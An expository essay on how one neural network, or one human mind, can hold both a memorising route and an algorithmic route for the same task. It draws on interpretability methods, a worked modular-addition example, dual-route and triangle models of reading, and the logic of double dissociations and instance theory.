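# Competing internal mechanisms for one task, and which of them governs behaviour off-distribution

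## How one network can hold two ways of solving a task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them gradually to lower the training loss, a score of how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a collection of examples. The loss depends only on the answers, not on how the network computes them, so a trained network can end up with more than one way of producing them. For example, it might have both a table of remembered answers and a general procedure that would also work on questions outside the training data.

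A route is one way a network can solve a task, which papers also call a mechanism, strategy, circuit or pathway. A memorising route retrieves answers stored for particular training items, while an algorithmic route computes the answer by steps that also work on new items. The idea is older than modern AI. Psychologists have long explained reading aloud by a memory for whole words alongside rules that turn letters into sounds. The routes mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs, so a high score on those inputs does not show which one the network is using. Which one it uses matters a good deal on unfamiliar inputs, where the routes can give different answers.

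### Why the training data leave the procedure open

A commuter rides the same train home every evening and always gets off at the right station. The commuter may get off at the sixth stop, or may get off when the platform sign shows the right name. Both rules give the same result on ordinary evenings, so even a year of them wouldn't show which rule the commuter follows. But if the train skips a closed station along the way, a commuter who counts stops will get off one station too far.

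That evening is off-distribution because it breaks a regularity that held on every earlier evening. New passengers and different weather alone would not make it so. The closed station also makes the evening a conflict input, one on which two routes give different answers, so the outcome shows which route determined it. Counting stops is a shortcut, a rule that works on past experience because of a regularity that need not hold elsewhere. A real commuter may well do both, counting out of habit and glancing at the sign.

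D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a learning system to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights, and then ran them on stress tests outside the training conditions. In every application they tried, from image recognition to health records, networks with nearly equal scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests. This variation suggests underspecification, because if the training data had contained a misleading cue that every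 good predictor must use, the networks should have failed in the same way.

In an extreme case, *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same randomly assigned labels, so there was no rule to learn and the networks could only memorise. After training, they agreed almost perfectly on those photographs. On unseen photographs, each network grew more confident as training went on, but the networks increasingly disagreed with one another. When networks were trained on the true labels, disagreement stayed low on unseen photographs too. So training data that contain a rule can determine behaviour on new inputs fairly well, at least when those inputs are of the same kind.

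Repeated training runs do not always differ much, even off-distribution. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real changes of setting, such as a new hospital or region, supplied several training settings per task and an off-distribution set for choosing between models. Excluding two datasets that measured off-distribution performance on small subgroups, repeated runs varied by an average of 2.6 percentage points off-distribution and 2.0 on familiar data. More varied training data seem to close some of the gap.

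When the training data allow more than one way of solving a task, the network's design and the course of training determine how much it relies on each. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. The networks in the study relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time, at the expense of one that was right 90% of the time, once the less reliable feature was 64 times larger in the input.

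These experiments compare separate networks, but a single network can also hold two routes. A loss that depends only on the network's answers does not directly penalize holding both, and each route can grow if it lowers the loss during part of training.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and their layout matters for how routes meet. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. The list passes through a stack of layers with two kinds of component. An attention head moves information from other tokens to the current one. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the information at a single token and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the residual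 stream after layer *L* as a running sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where *h*₀ stands for the input token and every component adds its own output to the total. At the end the model turns the total into one number per possible answer, the logit. Logits become probabilities by a fixed formula:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where *z* is the logit and the sum runs over all possible answers. Only differences between logits count. An answer that leads another by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable, since *e*² ≈ 7.4.

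Developers often fine-tune a model after its main training, which means training it further for a shorter time on narrower data. Fine-tuning may change the model's ways of solving a task or only how much it relies on each, and the model's answers on the new data may not reveal which.

Researchers study how a network produces its answers by intervening on it while it runs. Ablation switches a component off, by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see what the network loses. Activation patching copies a component's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, to see what information that activity carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component may make the network's answer worse because the component handles English, landmarks, or statements about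 places. The prompt "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so if patching in a component's activity from that prompt shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, this suggests that the component helps process which landmark is named.

### Present, contributing, governing

Claims about routes often conflate three questions. The first is whether a route is present, meaning that the network carries out its steps. The second is whether it contributes, meaning that the output would change, perhaps only slightly, without it. The third is whether it governs a particular input, meaning that the network gives that route's answer even when another route leads to a different one, and that changing the route changes the output.

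Much of the evidence that a mechanism is present in a network comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to recover information from the network's internal activity. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. Whatever had worked out the correct answer did not govern the model's output on those trials. Strictly, the result shows that the answer was present but doesn't establish that the network had a complete route to it, since the probe may have done part of the computation.

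The information that probes can decode from a network can also differ from the information that affects its predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the parts of the image that held the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions although probes found little there. *Use and usability* (2026) traces the difference between information a system could use and information it does use through philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

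Ablation is the usual test of whether a component contributes to a behaviour, but a small effect does not prove that the component contributed nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. An ablation therefore measures the effect of removing the component combined with the rest of the network's response.

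Showing which mechanism governs behaviour is hardest, because it requires an input on which the mechanisms conflict, or an intervention that creates a conflict. Even full access to the network may not yield a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different sets of components reproduced the same behaviour, and several different algorithms matched the same network. The safest claims about which mechanism governs are limited to the inputs and interventions they name.

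### How two routes combine

In a transformer, the outputs of two mechanisms naturally combine by addition, because every component adds to the same residual stream. Each mechanism raises the logit of its own answer. The one with the larger effect determines the model's answer, but the other still affects the output probabilities.

In a race between two routes, the first to finish supplies the answer and the slower one has no effect. This description fits people, whose reaction times psychologists can measure, better than it fits an ordinary transformer, which runs through the same number of layers for every token. In machine learning, "race" can also refer to competition during training. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the field, reports that when a network could solve a problem in several ways, the way it learns fastest tends to dominate. General solutions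 often have the advantage because many examples push the weights in the same direction. This competition affects which routes exist and how strong they are, but it doesn't settle which one will govern a given input later.

A gate is a part of the network that sets how much weight each route gets, based on the input. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses a strict version, in which the gates shut off every pathway except the one for the current kind of input and output. Other gates might only reduce a route's weight. In both cases, a route can remain intact while having little or no effect on the output, and a change in the gate alone can switch which route controls behaviour.

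The two routes may share parts, although the discussion so far has assumed that they are separate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts about people and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A small share of the training answers were wrong, so the models had to memorise those. A model has to identify the mentor to answer a new question, but in principle it could recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. Erasing the detectable traces of the mentor from the model's internal activity nevertheless impaired recall of the wrong answers, though less than it impaired correct answers to new questions. The memorising route had developed on top of the algorithmic one. In such a network, ablation cannot cleanly remove one route and spare the other, and the number of routes depends partly on how the network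 is described.

### A worked example

Suppose a network is trained on addition modulo 10, which means adding two digits and keeping the last digit of the sum, so that 8 + 4 gives 2. There are ten possible answers and a hundred ordered pairs of digits. The training set covers sixty of these pairs, a few of them with wrong labels.

The network has two routes, and their outputs add. A lookup table adds 6 to the logit of the answer stored for a trained pair, and adds 0 for any other pair. An algorithm adds 4 to the logit of the correct answer for every pair. All other logits are 0. For the unseen pair 6 + 9 only the algorithm has anything to add, so the correct answer, 5, gets a probability of *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 9), or 54.6 / 63.6, which is about 86%. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

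| Pair | Both routes working | Table ablated | Algorithm ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 4, trained with the correct label 2 | 2 (over 99.9%) | 2 (86%) | 2 (98%) |
| 6 + 9, unseen, correct answer 5 | 5 (86%) | 5 (86%) | no preference (10% each) |
| 7 + 6, trained with the wrong label 8, correct answer 3 | 8 (87%) | 3 (86%) | 8 (98%) |

On the clean trained pair, the network still answers 2 whichever route the experimenter removes. A network with only the table, only the algorithm, or both would score 100% on such pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by what removing their inputs does. In an AND gate, removing either input stops the effect. In an OR gate, the effect stops only when both inputs are removed. In an ADDER gate, removing an input takes away only that input's share of the effect. The two routes here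 form an OR gate when judged by the answer alone and an ADDER gate when judged by the logits. An experimenter who ablated one route at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that neither mattered.

Patching the table changes the network's answer, even though ablating it does not. If we copy the table's output from a run on 3 + 4, where it stores 7, into the run on 8 + 4, then 7 has a logit of 6 and 2 has a logit of 4, and the network answers 7 with a probability of 87%. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that when several parts are redundant, patching any one of them can be enough to change a decision even though ablating any one of them is not.

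The unseen pair shows that the network has the algorithm and uses it when the table has no stored answer. It does not show which route determines the output when the two give different answers. The pair is also new but still in-distribution; a request to add three digits would be a better candidate for an off-distribution input.

The experimenter needs the mislabelled pair to tell which route governs. On that pair the table governs, since its wrong answer, 8, comes out at 87%, and ablating the table brings back the correct answer at 86%. The algorithm still contributes, because without it the wrong answer would be at 98%. For the algorithm to govern, the table's push of 6 would only have to fall below the algorithm's push of 4. A gate that halved the table's push to 3 would bring back the correct answer at about 66% without changing either route.

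The two probabilities of the wrong answer, 87% and 98%, are also evidence about how the routes combine. If the routes competed in a strict race, or an all-or-nothing gate chose between them, removing the losing route would change nothing. Instead, the probability shifted while the answer stayed the same. This is what we would expect if the network adds the routes' outputs, though a gate that weakens routes without shutting them off would have the same effect.

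The least realistic number in the example is probably the zero that the table adds for unseen pairs, because Attri and Guth's memorising networks became confident about photographs they had not been trained on. In real networks, the two routes also don't always use separate neurons. In networks trained on modular addition with some wrong labels, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, could prune the memorising neurons and keep the rule, whereas Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found rule and memory entangled in the same neurons.

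## Reading aloud, brain damage and what a double dissociation can prove

English spelling is a good test case for the idea of a lookup table working beside a general procedure, because most words follow regular correspondences between letters and sounds but a sizeable minority do not. Skilled readers can pronounce both kinds, as well as strings of letters that are not words. Researchers cannot ablate part of a person's reading system, but strokes, injuries and dementia can damage it. Since the 1960s, neuropsychologists have inferred the structure of the healthy system from what patients with such damage can and cannot read.

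### Two ways from print to speech

*Double Dissociation*, by the philosopher Davies (2010), derives the dual-route model from two ways of pronouncing a printed word. A reader can look up the whole word in memory or convert its letters to sounds by rule. *Reading Aloud* (Robidoux and Besner, 2017) describes the computer version of the model, DRC ("dual-route cascaded"), which does both. The printed shapes activate letters, which feed two routes at once. On the lexical route, the letters activate the whole word's entry in a store of spellings, which activates its entry in a store of pronunciations. On the non-lexical route, rules convert the letters into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech, roughly from left to right. Both routes feed a single set of phoneme units, which drives speech.

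Each stage passes activity on before it has finished, so the contributions of the two routes combine at the phoneme level. This is closer to adding logits in a transformer than to a race that one route wins.

The lexical route is a memorising route and the non-lexical route is an algorithmic one. For MINT, both give the same pronunciation. For PINT, the lexical route gives the right vowel, but the rules make the word rhyme with "mint". The rules also sound out the silent letters in YACHT. An invented word such as SLINT has no entry to look up, so only the rules can pronounce it. From this we can work out what a reader would get wrong with only one route:

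| | Regular word (MINT) | Exception word (PINT, YACHT) | Nonword (SLINT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes working | correct | correct | correct |
| Lexical route lost | correct | regularised, so PINT rhymes with "mint" | correct |
| Non-lexical route lost | correct | correct | no pronunciation |

Regular words cannot show which route a reader is using, just as the correctly labelled pairs could not in the modular addition example. PINT is a conflict input, and healthy readers pronounce it correctly, so the lexical route governs there. But they take longer to read exception words than regular ones, which suggests that the rules still favour the wrong vowel. English has many exception words. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* cites "talk" and "walk", which have a silent letter, and "door" and "have", in which a letter takes one of its less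 common sounds.

### What patients can and cannot read

Acquired dyslexia is a reading disorder caused by brain damage in someone who could already read. Patients with surface dyslexia read regular words and nonwords well but pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), cites the extreme case of KT, who read every regular word and nonword correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Phonological dyslexia is the opposite disorder. The patient WB, whom Funnell described in 1983, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest nonwords. KT's lexical route seems to be damaged, while WB seems to have lost the non-lexical route.

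Neither case is pure, since KT still read nearly half of the irregular words and WB got a tenth of the real words wrong. DRC's developers can easily change its settings to produce purer cases than any known patient, in which one kind of reading disappears and the rest stays perfect. Davies reports that Max Coltheart, the psychologist who led the work on DRC, replies that whether an injury can abolish one route and spare the other depends on how the routes are laid out in the brain, which the model doesn't describe. This is a fair reply, but it means the model can predict little about how often each pattern should occur.

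Using patients to draw conclusions about healthy readers also requires what Coltheart calls subtractivity, the assumption that brain damage can remove parts of the system but cannot add new ones. Patients may still find a workaround that uses the remaining parts, and many improve quickly after an injury. A patient's scores reflect both the damage and the brain's response to it, as with the zebra finches whose song recovered.

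A third disorder, deep dyslexia, did the most to change theories of how readers reach the meaning of a word. After a missile injury to the left side of the brain, the patient GR read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". "Guilty" and "hangman" are close in meaning but share no phonemes, so GR could hardly have sounded the word out. These errors pointed to a direct path from print to meaning, whereas the leading theory of the 1960s held that readers must convert print to sound before they can understand it. When the psychologist John Marshall first heard from a colleague, Freda Newcombe, that a patient had read "canary" as "parrot", he told her she must be mistaken. Researchers have since compared the errors of ablated language models with those of people with deep dyslexia.

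### The triangle model

The original argument for two routes assumed that no single mechanism could pronounce both exception words and nonwords. Mark Seidenberg challenged this in 1988 with a neural network that had one pathway from spelling to sound. After training on 2,897 one-syllable words, the network pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, exceptions included, but it was worse than people at nonwords. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues largely fixed that by changing how the network represented letters and sounds. Their version learned all 2,998 training words and read nonwords about as well as healthy adults do, which showed that a single mechanism can pronounce both.

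Bullinaria shows how such a network learns regularities without storing a rule. In a partly trained network, further training on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", because the two words need the same changes to the weights. Training on "pint" increased the error on "tint", and training on "comb" had little effect. When many words share a pattern, their weight changes add up, while conflicting changes tend to cancel. The network therefore learns consistent words sooner and more securely, though it can learn an exception word equally well if the word occurs often enough.

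The full triangle model connects three groups of units, for spelling, sound and meaning. Spelling can activate sound directly or by way of meaning, and the two pathways develop a division of labour during training. The training error depends only on their combined output, so once the meaning pathway pushes a rare exception word such as "pint" towards the right sound, the direct pathway is under less pressure to learn it. The direct pathway comes to specialise in words that are frequent, typical or both. When Plaut and colleagues reduced the contribution from meaning, the model regularised exception words as patients with surface dyslexia do, pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint", even though it had no list of rules or dictionary of whole words.

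If readers rely on meaning to pronounce exception words, as this account holds, people who lose word meanings should develop surface dyslexia. *Do You Read How I Read?* (Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2016) summarises an earlier study of 51 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. In these patients, the loss of meaning was closely associated with the loss of the ability to read exception words. *The Role of the Left Anterior Temporal Lobe* found that patients with a form of aphasia that erodes word meaning regularised more exception words than healthy people or people with Alzheimer's disease. The dual-route model does not predict this association, but its defenders suggest that the brain areas for the two abilities may lie side by side, so that the disease usually damages both.

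The main evidence against the triangle account comes from patients who have lost meanings but can still read exception words. Wilson and Martínez-Cuitiño (2012), in *Semantic Dementia without Surface Dyslexia in Spanish*, describe M.B., who read irregular loan words correctly despite severely impaired comprehension of them. Three of the 51 patients also read rare exception words normally at first. Plaut replied that people differ in how they divide the work between the direct and meaning pathways. In simulations, networks trained with weak support from meaning developed a more capable direct pathway, which could still read exception words after the meaning pathway was gone. In line with this, all three patients developed surface dyslexia as their disease progressed.

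Coltheart called this explanation circular, because the only evidence of how a patient used to read was the pattern it was meant to explain. Woollams and colleagues partly answered this by testing healthy readers, 32 in one experiment and 129 in another. They measured how heavily each person relies on meaning when reading exception words. Readers who scored high got more help with exception words from meanings that are easy to picture, and they tended to read nonwords more slowly. An earlier brain-imaging study had found that the same measure predicted activity in a region that processes meaning. Healthy readers therefore seem to differ in the way Plaut's reply requires, although this doesn't show how M.B. read before the illness.

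Both models now contain two routes, and the dispute is about what each one does. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), reviewing the research in *The reading brain*, treat it as agreed that reading uses one mapping for parts of words and another for whole words. In the dual-route model, only the lexical route can read an exception word correctly. In the triangle model, both pathways contribute, so even complete loss of the meaning pathway need not impair the reading of exception words. The same kind of redundancy hid the effects of ablation in the modular addition example.

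### From opposite patients to separate routes

KT and WB together form a double dissociation. Brain damage impaired KT's reading of exception words but spared nonwords, while it impaired WB's reading of nonwords but spared words. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 because a dissociation in one direction may only show that one task is harder. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, the rare words may simply be harder, so we would not conclude that the brain has a separate system for them. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less plausible, because neither task can then be harder for everyone.

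Some double dissociations can come from different amounts of damage to a single system. Suppose one system reads both exception words and nonwords. Nonword reading declines in proportion to the damage, while exception-word reading stays nearly intact until about half the system is gone and then drops sharply. A patient with 30% damage might read 95% of exception words and 70% of nonwords, which looks like mild phonological dyslexia. A patient with 65% damage might read 20% of exception words and 35% of nonwords, which looks like surface dyslexia. Tim Shallice called such patterns resource artefacts.

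We can recognise this artefact because the first patient does better on both tasks. We can rule it out only if each patient does better than the other on one task. KT and WB seem to meet this condition, since KT read all the nonwords and WB almost none, while WB read 90% of real words and KT only 47% of irregular ones. The comparison is slightly inexact because WB's score includes regular words.

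A crossover of this kind still does not prove that each task has its own route. Plaut showed this in 1995 with a network that read 40 words through their meanings. Forward connections from spelling produced a rough first version of a word's meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then refined it. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the loop could do more to refine them. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections into the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Two patients show a similar contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%.

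Every connection in the network took part in reading both abstract and concrete words, so neither kind of word had its own route. But the two damaged sites performed different steps. Bullinaria therefore regards the disagreement over whether the network contained modules as mostly about terminology. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the network had functionally different parts, but it would have misled anyone who took one part to be for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

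Bullinaria and Nick Chater reported in 1995 that opposite deficits generally cannot arise in a network without even this much internal division, provided that the network is large enough. They trained networks on many items that followed a regular mapping and a few that broke it, for example 224 regular and 16 random items. They then damaged the networks by removing units or connections, shrinking the weights or adding noise. Small networks sometimes lost the regular items and kept the irregular ones, which produced a convincing double dissociation. Larger networks lost the irregular items first, whatever the type of damage.

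Bullinaria traces the difference to how much each connection contributes to an output. In a network with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), many individual contributions were larger than the total, because other contributions cancelled them. Removing one of these could change the output drastically. With 100 hidden units, this was rare. In effect, a single unit in the small network acted as a module. Avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. Ablation results from very small networks are therefore somewhat suspect.

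Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 result. Both frequency and regularity make an item more resistant to damage, so a frequent irregular item can outlast a rare regular one. When irregular items appeared roughly 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Bullinaria could obtain a true crossover in a single distributed network by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections. This took careful balancing, but it is not wholly artificial, because irregular English words do tend to be frequent.

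Chance can also produce opposite deficits. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett argued that apparent double dissociations in a single-route network are the two tails of a bell curve, because random damage, repeated often enough, will produce a few extreme results in each direction. In 2006, Plunkett and Bandelow followed this up by making 13,720 damaged copies of a single-route network that produced plurals and past tenses. Each copy was missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a task as intact at 95% or more of its original performance and as impaired at 50% or less. By that standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

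The probability that two copies picked at random would form this double dissociation is

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

which agrees with the estimate that Davies gives. That seems to make chance a poor explanation, but neuropsychologists don't pick patients at random. The patients who become famous are those with the clearest dissociations. A field that examined thousands of patients and reported the most striking ones could well find the single reversed case.

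### Reversed association and state-trace plots

In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test than the double dissociation, which they called a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), define it as a combination of two findings. Performance on both tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions. Performance improves on one task and worsens on the other between a second pair, which may share a condition with the first.

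Suppose that a group of readers gives these results:

| Condition | Exception words correct | Nonwords correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: long display | 90% | 80% |
| B: short display | 70% | 60% |
| C: short display, with instructions to sound out every letter | 60% | 75% |

From B to A, both scores rise. From B to C, the score for exception words falls and the score for nonwords rises. A single process with efficiency *p* cannot explain both scores in all three conditions if each score always moves in one direction as *p* increases. If a higher *p* improves both scores, the change from B to C is impossible. If it improves one and harms the other, the change from B to A is impossible.

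The same argument has a graphical form, the state-trace plot. Each condition becomes a point, with the score on one task along the horizontal axis and the score on the other along the vertical axis. If the scores are *t*₁ = *g*₁(*p*) and *t*₂ = *g*₂(*p*), and if both functions only ever rise or only ever fall, then

$$t_2 = g_2\left(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\right)$$

and the points must lie on one curve that never changes direction. In the example, putting the conditions in order of exception-word score gives nonword scores of 75, 60 and 80. The line through them goes down and then up.

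The argument depends heavily on the condition that neither function changes direction. Dunn and Kirsner concluded that a reversed association requires two processes that can vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counter-example in which the first process completely determines the second. The score on one task is *p*₁ + *p*₂, and *p*₂ = −*p*₁². The score is therefore *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on a second task always rises with *p*₁, the two tasks show a reversed association, although only *p*₁ is free to vary.

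Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, make a more basic objection, partly to how others have used the method, which Bamber invented in 1979. They prove that, under weak assumptions, the plot shows how many parameters (adjustable quantities in a model of the tasks) vary across the conditions. When one parameter varies, the points lie on a single curve, which may bend back on itself. When two or more vary, the points can fill an area. But the number of varying parameters doesn't determine the number of systems, because two varying parameters may belong to one system, and a model with several systems may have only one parameter that varies.

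In their example, an experimenter fires a cannonball, varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and records the greatest height, the time in the air and the distance travelled. Two parameters explain all the results. One observer may see a single process, motion under Newton's laws. A second may see two, one that sets the speed and another the direction. A third may also see two, horizontal motion and vertical motion. All three have the same plot, so they cannot use it to settle their disagreement.

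Ashby and Bamber formally define a single-system model as one in which any parameter change that affects one task also affects the other. They prove that a single-system model can reproduce any plot of performance on one task against the other from a multiple-system model, and vice versa, unless the plot contains a horizontal or vertical line, where performance changes on one task and stays exactly the same on the other. No single-system model in their sense allows this, but distinguishing a flat line from a slight slope takes a very large sample. KT's perfect score on nonwords looks like a case of no change, but a small loss might not show because scores cannot go above 100%.

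Davies describes a reading network that illustrates the objection. Christopher Kello and colleagues trained it until it performed perfectly, then changed one setting, the gain, which multiplies the input to every hidden unit. At low gain the network handled new items better than exceptions, and at high gain it did the opposite. These patterns resembled surface and phonological dyslexia, respectively. If the amount of general damage to such a network also varied, there would be two varying parameters, and the network could produce a reversed association with only one pathway.

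Researchers have also drawn the opposite conclusion from these plots. One reanalysis of 28 studies of how people learn categories found that nearly all the results fell on a single curve that never changed direction, and concluded that many of the reported dissociations had disappeared. Ashby and Bamber prove that such a curve rules out double dissociations but not single ones, which nearly all of those studies had reported.

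### A dissociation as ordinary evidence

These objections refute a strict rule that a double dissociation always implies separate routes. Davies argues that neuropsychologists never needed the rule. No observation logically entails the theory that explains it, in this field or any other. A dissociation supports a theory to the extent that the theory makes it more likely than rival theories do. If *T*₂ is a two-route theory, *T*₁ a one-route theory and *D* the double dissociation, Bayes' theorem gives

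$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the evidence, and the one before it is the strength of the evidence. Suppose a double dissociation is 100 times as likely under two routes as under one. Someone who started at 10 to 1 against two routes should end at 10 to 1 in favour, but someone who had other reasons to start at 1,000 to 1 against should still be at 10 to 1 against.

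Computer models can supply the missing probabilities. Plunkett and Bandelow's network gives an estimate for one route, and Davies suggests damaging a network with two built-in routes in the same way to get the other estimate. The relative frequency of the two deficits is also evidence. One was 126 times as common as the other in the single-route network, whereas damage to two separate routes might give a more even balance. Evidence that the patients' injuries lie in different parts of the brain would further support separate routes. Teuber's original definition required different injury sites, but later neuropsychologists dropped that requirement.

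For reading, the evidence favours more than one pathway. Bullinaria reports that damaged single-pathway models reproduce surface dyslexia, including its regularisation errors, but not phonological dyslexia. WB is therefore harder for a one-route theory to explain than KT is. Comparing the two patients is much less useful for choosing between the dual-route and triangle models, because both models have a second pathway that could survive in WB. Better evidence on that question is how often patients lose word meanings but still read exception words correctly, and so far such patients seem to be a small minority.

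### A network that repeats words

Researchers can simulate brain damage in neural networks instead of waiting for patients. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2025) does this for the task of hearing a word and saying it back. Psychologists explain this task, too, by a lexical route for known words and a sublexical route that maps sounds directly to speech. Part of the evidence for two routes is that some patients' errors depend on how common a word is, while other patients' errors depend on its syllables.

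The network had an encoder, which turned a sequence of phonemes into an internal state, and a decoder, which turned that state back into phonemes. Nothing in the design separated a lexical route from a sublexical one, so any division would have to emerge from training. The training data contained the 30,000 most frequent English words, with common words appearing more often, and the best networks learned to repeat all of them. Dager and colleagues tested 1,200 real and invented words, which varied in length and in whether they had parts such as "re-". The real words also varied in frequency. The researchers discarded invented words that were too similar to a word in the training data.

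They then systematically removed units from the trained network and repeated the tests to see whether its errors would resemble those of patients. The networks reproduced several effects seen in people but seemed to differ from people in other ways.

A double dissociation between real and invented words would be hard to obtain from this task even if a network did have two routes, because word repetition has no irregular words like PINT. The correct response is always the input phonemes in order, so an intact sublexical route could repeat every real word even if the lexical route were gone. Damage could harm invented words alone, since only the sublexical route supports them, but there would be little reason to expect it to harm real words alone. A network with a single mechanism could show the same one-sided pattern if invented words were harder for it. A better test would train the network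 to give an irregular response to some words, so that memory and rule conflict, and then remove units.

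## How control shifts between memory and procedure in people and animals

Patients with brain damage can show what each route does, but researchers rarely know how a patient performed before the damage. By studying practice, they can follow the same healthy person from one way of solving a task to another. A young child works out 4 + 3 by counting on from 4, and some years later seems simply to know that the answer is 7. The older child can still count, but counting may no longer supply the answer. Rats learning a maze go through a similar change, and researchers can numb part of a rat's brain for a few minutes to see which route takes over.

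### Practice as a race

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) explained automatic performance as retrieval from memory. A beginner starts with an algorithm, which is slow but works for any item. Each time the person attends to an item, memory stores a separate record, called an instance, of that encounter and its answer. When the item appears again, the algorithm and the retrieval of each stored instance start together. Whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

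In this theory, practice increases the number of instances but doesn't speed up the algorithm or the retrieval of any single instance. The more instances there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be retrieved unusually quickly, just as the fastest of fifty runners will usually beat the fastest of five.

Suppose that the algorithm always takes 1.5 seconds. Each instance takes a random time with an average of 4 seconds and an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of still waiting for it after *t* seconds is *e*^(−*t*/4). Memory loses only if all *n* instances take longer than 1.5 seconds, so

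$$P(\text{memory wins}) = 1 - \left(e^{-1.5/4}\right)^n = 1 - e^{-0.375n}$$

and the average time to answer is this probability multiplied by 4/*n*, or 1.5 seconds when there are no instances.

| Stored instances of the item | Memory wins | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a new item) | never | 1.50 s |
| 1 | 31% | 1.25 s |
| 2 | 53% | 1.06 s |
| 5 | 85% | 0.68 s |
| 10 | 98% | 0.39 s |

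When memory holds only one instance of an item, retrieving it takes on average more than twice as long as running the algorithm, but retrieval times vary so much that memory still finishes first on almost a third of trials. A new item has no stored instance, so the algorithm always supplies the answer. Someone who has practised twelve problems hundreds of times should therefore solve a thirteenth at a beginner's speed.

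The table also shows that each extra instance saves less time than the one before. Practice has this effect in nearly every skill that psychologists have measured, from rolling cigars to proving theorems in geometry. The usual description is a power law:

$$RT = a + bN^{-c}$$

Here *RT* is the response time after *N* practice trials, *a* is the fastest time the person can reach, *b* is the time that practice can save, and *c* is the learning rate. Logan proved that the time taken by the fastest of *N* retrievals follows such a curve for a broad class of distributions. The spread of response times should shrink with the same exponent *c*, a prediction no other theory made at the time. The proof does not strictly hold while the algorithm is still in the race, but the curves fitted simulated races closely. On average across those simulations, memory retrieval finished before the algorithm on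 84% of trials after 32 presentations of an item.

### A choice at the start of each trial

A race requires both routes to run at once without slowing each other down. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, argued that people cannot do this in mental arithmetic. Each step of a calculation is itself a retrieval from memory, and on his account attention allows only one retrieval to finish at a time. Direct retrieval of the answer therefore competes with the first step of the algorithm, and the more active of the two suppresses the other and continues alone. This is closer to an all-or-nothing gate than to a race, although the choice of route results from the competition itself.

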